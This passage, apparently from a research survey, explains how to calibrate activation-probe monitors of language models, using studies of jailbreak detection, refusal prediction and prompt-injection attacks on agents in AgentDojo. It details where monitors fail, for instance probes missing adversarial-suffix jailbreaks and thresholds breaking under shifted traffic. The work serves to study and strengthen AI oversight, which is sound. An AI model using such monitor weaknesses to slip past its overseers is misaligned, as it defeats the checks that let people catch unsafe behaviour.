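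The study also tested an ordinary linear probe on 12 families of jailbreaks and four models. Its mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95, but at thresholds set for 1% false alarms it caught only 19–42% of attacks on average. Detection varied widely around that average. On Llama-2 and Llama-3, the probe caught almost none of the attacks with odd suffixes, even at thresholds set for 5% false alarms, while a simple measure of the text's improbability caught all of them.

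### False alarms per task

An agent may go through dozens of checks during one task, and a single false alarm is enough to interrupt it. Suppose that each check on a harmless task raises a false alarm with probability p, independently of the others. One check stays silent with probability 1 − p, so n checks all stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

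1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, the monitor interrupts 22.6% of harmless tasks that involve five checks, 40.1% of those with ten and 92.3% of those with 50. To interrupt only 5% of harmless tasks with ten checks, p would have to be about 0.51%.

Checks on the same task are rarely independent. Suppose a task has ten checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If they all react to the same alarming word, they raise false alarms together, and the rate per task stays at 5%. If their false alarms never coincide, the rate per task is 50%. In general, for n checks that each have a false-alarm rate of p, the rate per task lies between p and the smaller of np and 1. Testing more individual checks can't narrow this range, because the rate per task depends on how often checks on the same task raise false alarms together.

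The solution is to calibrate on whole tasks. A monitor interrupts a task exactly when the task's highest score exceeds the threshold, so an operator can record the highest score from each harmless task and set the threshold from those scores. This requires no assumption about how the checks relate to one another. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this method for a probe on models that control robots. Two other studies count false alarms in a similar way, although their monitors mainly read text or records of actions instead of activations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts a false alarm if any step of a safe output crosses the threshold, and *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts one for each successful agent run that the monitor interrupts.

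### Certifying a threshold

A monitor's false-positive rate can exceed 5% even if its threshold was chosen so that only 5% of a sample of harmless cases score above it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses a simulation to show that this happens often. Suppose an operator has 100 harmless cases and sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score, so that five cases exceed it. The true false-positive rate is above 5% whenever five or fewer of the 100 cases come from the top 5% of all harmless scores, which happens 62% of the time.

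A stricter threshold leaves a margin for bad luck. If the operator uses the second-highest score, the true rate is above 5% only when at most one of the 100 cases comes from the top 5%, which happens 3.7% of the time. With the third-highest score, the figure is 11.8%. An operator who wants 95% confidence should therefore choose the second-highest. More generally, with m harmless cases and the threshold at the r-th highest score,

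P(true rate > α) = Σⱼ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, for j = 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m, and α is the limit. Gao uses the largest r for which this probability is at most 5%. If several cases have the same score, the probability can only be lower, provided that the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold.

The highest score, r = 1, gives the strictest threshold available. Its false-alarm rate exceeds the limit α only if all m cases fall outside the top α of harmless scores, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. For a 5% limit, that probability is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.8% with 59, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 cases. A 1% limit requires 299. In the earlier example, half the alarms would be right at a false-alarm rate of 0.064%, and a limit that low requires about 4,660 cases.

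The threshold must be set using harmless cases that weren't used to train the probe. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the guarantee on the false-alarm rate requires no minimum amount of training data. The calculation doesn't use target cases either, so a certified threshold may still catch very few of them.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. *Conformal* methods keep the false-positive rate to at most 5% on average over all the calibration sets an operator might draw. This takes only 19 harmless cases if the threshold is set at their highest score. A new harmless case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a one in 20 chance of scoring above the other 19. But the false-positive rate of an individual threshold can still be well above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on wrong answers to maths problems. As expected, they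 caught more of them with the weaker guarantee, because it allows a less strict threshold.

Strict thresholds also require fine-grained scores. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values, so the threshold could fall in only a few places. A threshold tuned on validation data to limit false positives to 1% had a false-positive rate of 4.0% on new emails. A conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the same change lowered detection from 88.7% to 56.4%. Probes have an advantage here because their scores are weighted sums of thousands of numbers and seldom tie.

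All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases resemble future ones. Gao's also requires the cases to be independent, so 59 messages from one customer don't count as 59 cases.

### The four settings

Gao distinguishes three levels of claim. *Representation accessibility* means that a probe ranks new cases well. *Restricted predictive value* means that activations also improve on a monitor that reads the same visible text. *Alarm-policy validity* requires a certified threshold, false alarms within the limit on test data, a test set that meets a minimum size fixed in advance, and a monitor that catches at least 80% of targets. Gao chose the 80% figure before analysing the thresholds and doesn't present it as a universal standard.

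The table shows results for monitors that combine activations with text. The percentages in brackets are the false-positive rates on the test data.

| Setting | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) | Restricted predictive value |
| Refusal prediction | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) | Restricted predictive value |
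| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) | Representation accessibility |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | Representation accessibility |

On high-stakes inputs, a monitor that used only the text's words caught 37.8% of targets at the 5% limit. Adding activations raised this by 26.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). At the 10% limit, the gain was 7.6 points and might have been due to chance. Activations alone caught 50.0% at the 5% limit, not clearly better than the words alone. The test cases appear to be the 604 medical reports on which McKenzie and colleagues' probes had done unusually well at strict thresholds, so results might be worse on other high-stakes conversations.

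The evidence for activations is stronger in refusal prediction, where the monitor must predict, before Llama-3.2-3B writes anything, whether it will refuse a request. The text monitor was a strong baseline because it included three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It caught 61.3% of refusals at the 5% limit and 74.1% at the 10% limit. Adding activations raised detection to 71.9% and 78.2% and also reduced false alarms. Of the 969 test requests, 207 had appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the gain at the 5% limit was 8.3 points instead of 10.6, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

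AgentDojo tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Just before the agent responds to that output, the monitor reads the agent's activations and predicts whether the attack will succeed. Gao ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times on each case and treated the ten attempts as one unit, which might suit a system that retries its tasks. At the 10% limit, the text monitor and the combined monitor each caught 22 of the 38 cases that included a successful attack, and each raised false alarms on 15 of the 75 cases that included a safe attempt (20.0%). The activation-only monitor caught 20 cases and raised false alarms on 14 (18.7%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only about 0.2%.

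A secondary monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% limit. These two results are not fully comparable, because the AUROC is based on single attempts and the detection rate on groups of ten. The monitor caught four cases at the looser limit and raised no false alarms at either limit, so its thresholds may have been too high for the test data.

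The choice of unit greatly affected the results. When Gao used only one of the ten attempts per case and recalibrated, the combined monitor caught from 0% to 95.7% at the 10% limit, depending on the attempt.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent working in customer-management software will fail its task. With only 23 harmless calibration cases, even a threshold at the highest score would have had a 31% chance of exceeding the 5% limit and an 8.9% chance of exceeding the 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore sets no threshold, and the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao does not report this as a false-positive rate of zero. Under the weaker conformal guarantee, 23 cases would have been enough to set a threshold.

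These results do not establish how often activation monitors fail in practice. Gao didn't choose the settings at random, and had already seen earlier results on high-stakes inputs and refusals. The two agent tests followed plans fixed in advance, but both used a single layer of one small model. Both were also smaller than their required minimum, since AgentDojo had 38 attack cases instead of 40 and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 harmless cases instead of 29. The audit doesn't include attackers who adapt to the monitor, or measure the burden of reviews and interruptions. Gao also didn't match the computation available to the text monitors and the probes, so the audit can't show which performs better for the same amount of computation.

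### Three separate failures

*Too little calibration data* prevented any alarm on ST-WebAgentBench, and it probably also limited the high-stakes monitor. With 69 harmless cases, the only threshold Gao could certify for a 5% limit was the highest score among them. The resulting false-alarm rate was 0.66%, far below the limit, and some of the missed cases may have scored just under the threshold. Collecting more harmless cases solves this problem.

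Calibration doesn't solve the problem of overlapping scores. In refusal prediction, Gao had 372 calibration cases, but even an uncertified threshold aimed at 5% false alarms caught only 74.8% of refusals with activations alone, because too many harmless requests scored as high as the ones the model refused. The operator then needs a better signal. Schirmer and colleagues kept the same calibration method but replaced a specialised checker of mathematical reasoning with the probabilities that the model writing the text had assigned to its own words. With false alarms held to about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%.

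Training the probe for the range of false-positive rates that matters may also help. When Gao tried this on refusals, detection at the 10% false-positive limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1% while AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so choosing by AUROC would have selected the worse probe for that limit. But Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

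Changed conditions explain the excess false alarms on AgentDojo. *Beyond AUROC* found the same problem on a larger scale. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions, its linear probe flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts from real users. New thresholds based on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5% or less, but average detection dropped from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The old thresholds had caught more attacks only by flagging many more harmless prompts, because the probe's scores for the two overlap.

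Changed conditions can also make the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap more. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, a probe built for transfer between models caught 82.0% of harmful cases in one dataset on its own model, at a false-positive rate of 10%. A probe transferred directly from another model caught 55.4%, a larger drop than one would expect from AUROC.

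An overall false-positive rate can hide differences between groups of users. In AgentDojo, which covers several kinds of work, both of the text monitor's false alarms at the 5% limit were on tasks in the messaging application Slack. Its false-positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on those tasks. Certifying a threshold for all traffic together does not guarantee the false-positive rate for any one group, and certifying each group separately takes at least 59 harmless cases from each.

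### Matching the use to the evidence

How much evidence an alarm needs depends on what happens when it is wrong.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | An unnecessary record | Good ranking on new data |
| Triage for human review | A wasted review | The share of violations among the highest-scoring cases in live traffic |
| Escalation to a stronger check | Extra computation or a delay | False alarms per task in live traffic, and the stronger check's accuracy on the cases it receives |
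| Blocking | An interrupted user or an abandoned task | A certified threshold per task, confirmed on live traffic; detection rates for each kind of attack; evidence that stopping the task helps |

Triage can work with a weak alarm and no certified threshold, because reviewers with time for 500 cases can take the 500 that score highest. In the example with a million requests, reviewers who picked cases at random would read about 1,000 for every violation they found. With the monitor, they would read about 79 at a false-positive rate of 5%, or 11 at 0.66%. At the lower rate, about 91% of the alarms would still be false, which would be unacceptable if each alarm blocked a user, but a reviewer would be about 90 times as likely to find a violation in each case as with random selection.

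Escalation, as in the cascades described earlier, can make such an alarm fairly reliable. If a stronger model reviews the 7,235 alarms raised at the 0.66% rate, confirms 90% of the violations and clears 99% of the harmless requests, 578 correct alarms and 66 false ones remain. But the stronger model would have to clear 99% of the harmless requests that the probe had wrongly flagged, and these may be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

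Bista and colleagues use one score to choose among several actions. They compute the share of harmless calibration emails that look at least as suspicious as the new one, counting the new email itself. Above 10%, the email passes. At 10% or less it goes to an analyst, at 1% or less to a specialist, and at 0.5% or less the system blocks it automatically, though staff can reverse the block. Each threshold also limits the average share of harmless emails that receive that action or a stricter one. With 999,000 harmless requests, the 0.5% limit would still allow about 5,000 wrongful blocks, so a large service would need a much lower limit for blocking and far more calibration cases.

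Blocking also depends on timing. Huang and colleagues tested a simple anomaly detector that caught every failed agent run on three of four benchmarks, but on average it raised the alarm with only 4–8% of the run left. Their own monitor raised the alarm earlier, with 15–39% left. It caught 56–93% of failures, depending on the benchmark, at thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, though the actual rate on one benchmark was 11–13%.

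Even an early and accurate alarm may do harm if the intervention is worse than the problem. Gao cites work by Vasudev and colleagues in which a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 made agents less successful when it was used to trigger interventions. An operator who plans to block or interrupt tasks should therefore compare outcomes with and without the intervention.

A shadow deployment like Anthropic's can be used to estimate an upper limit on false alarms without labelled traffic, before the monitor blocks anyone. Estimating how many violations the monitor misses takes more work because it requires labelled violations. If only one request in 1,000 is a violation, a random sample of 10,000 requests contains only about ten.
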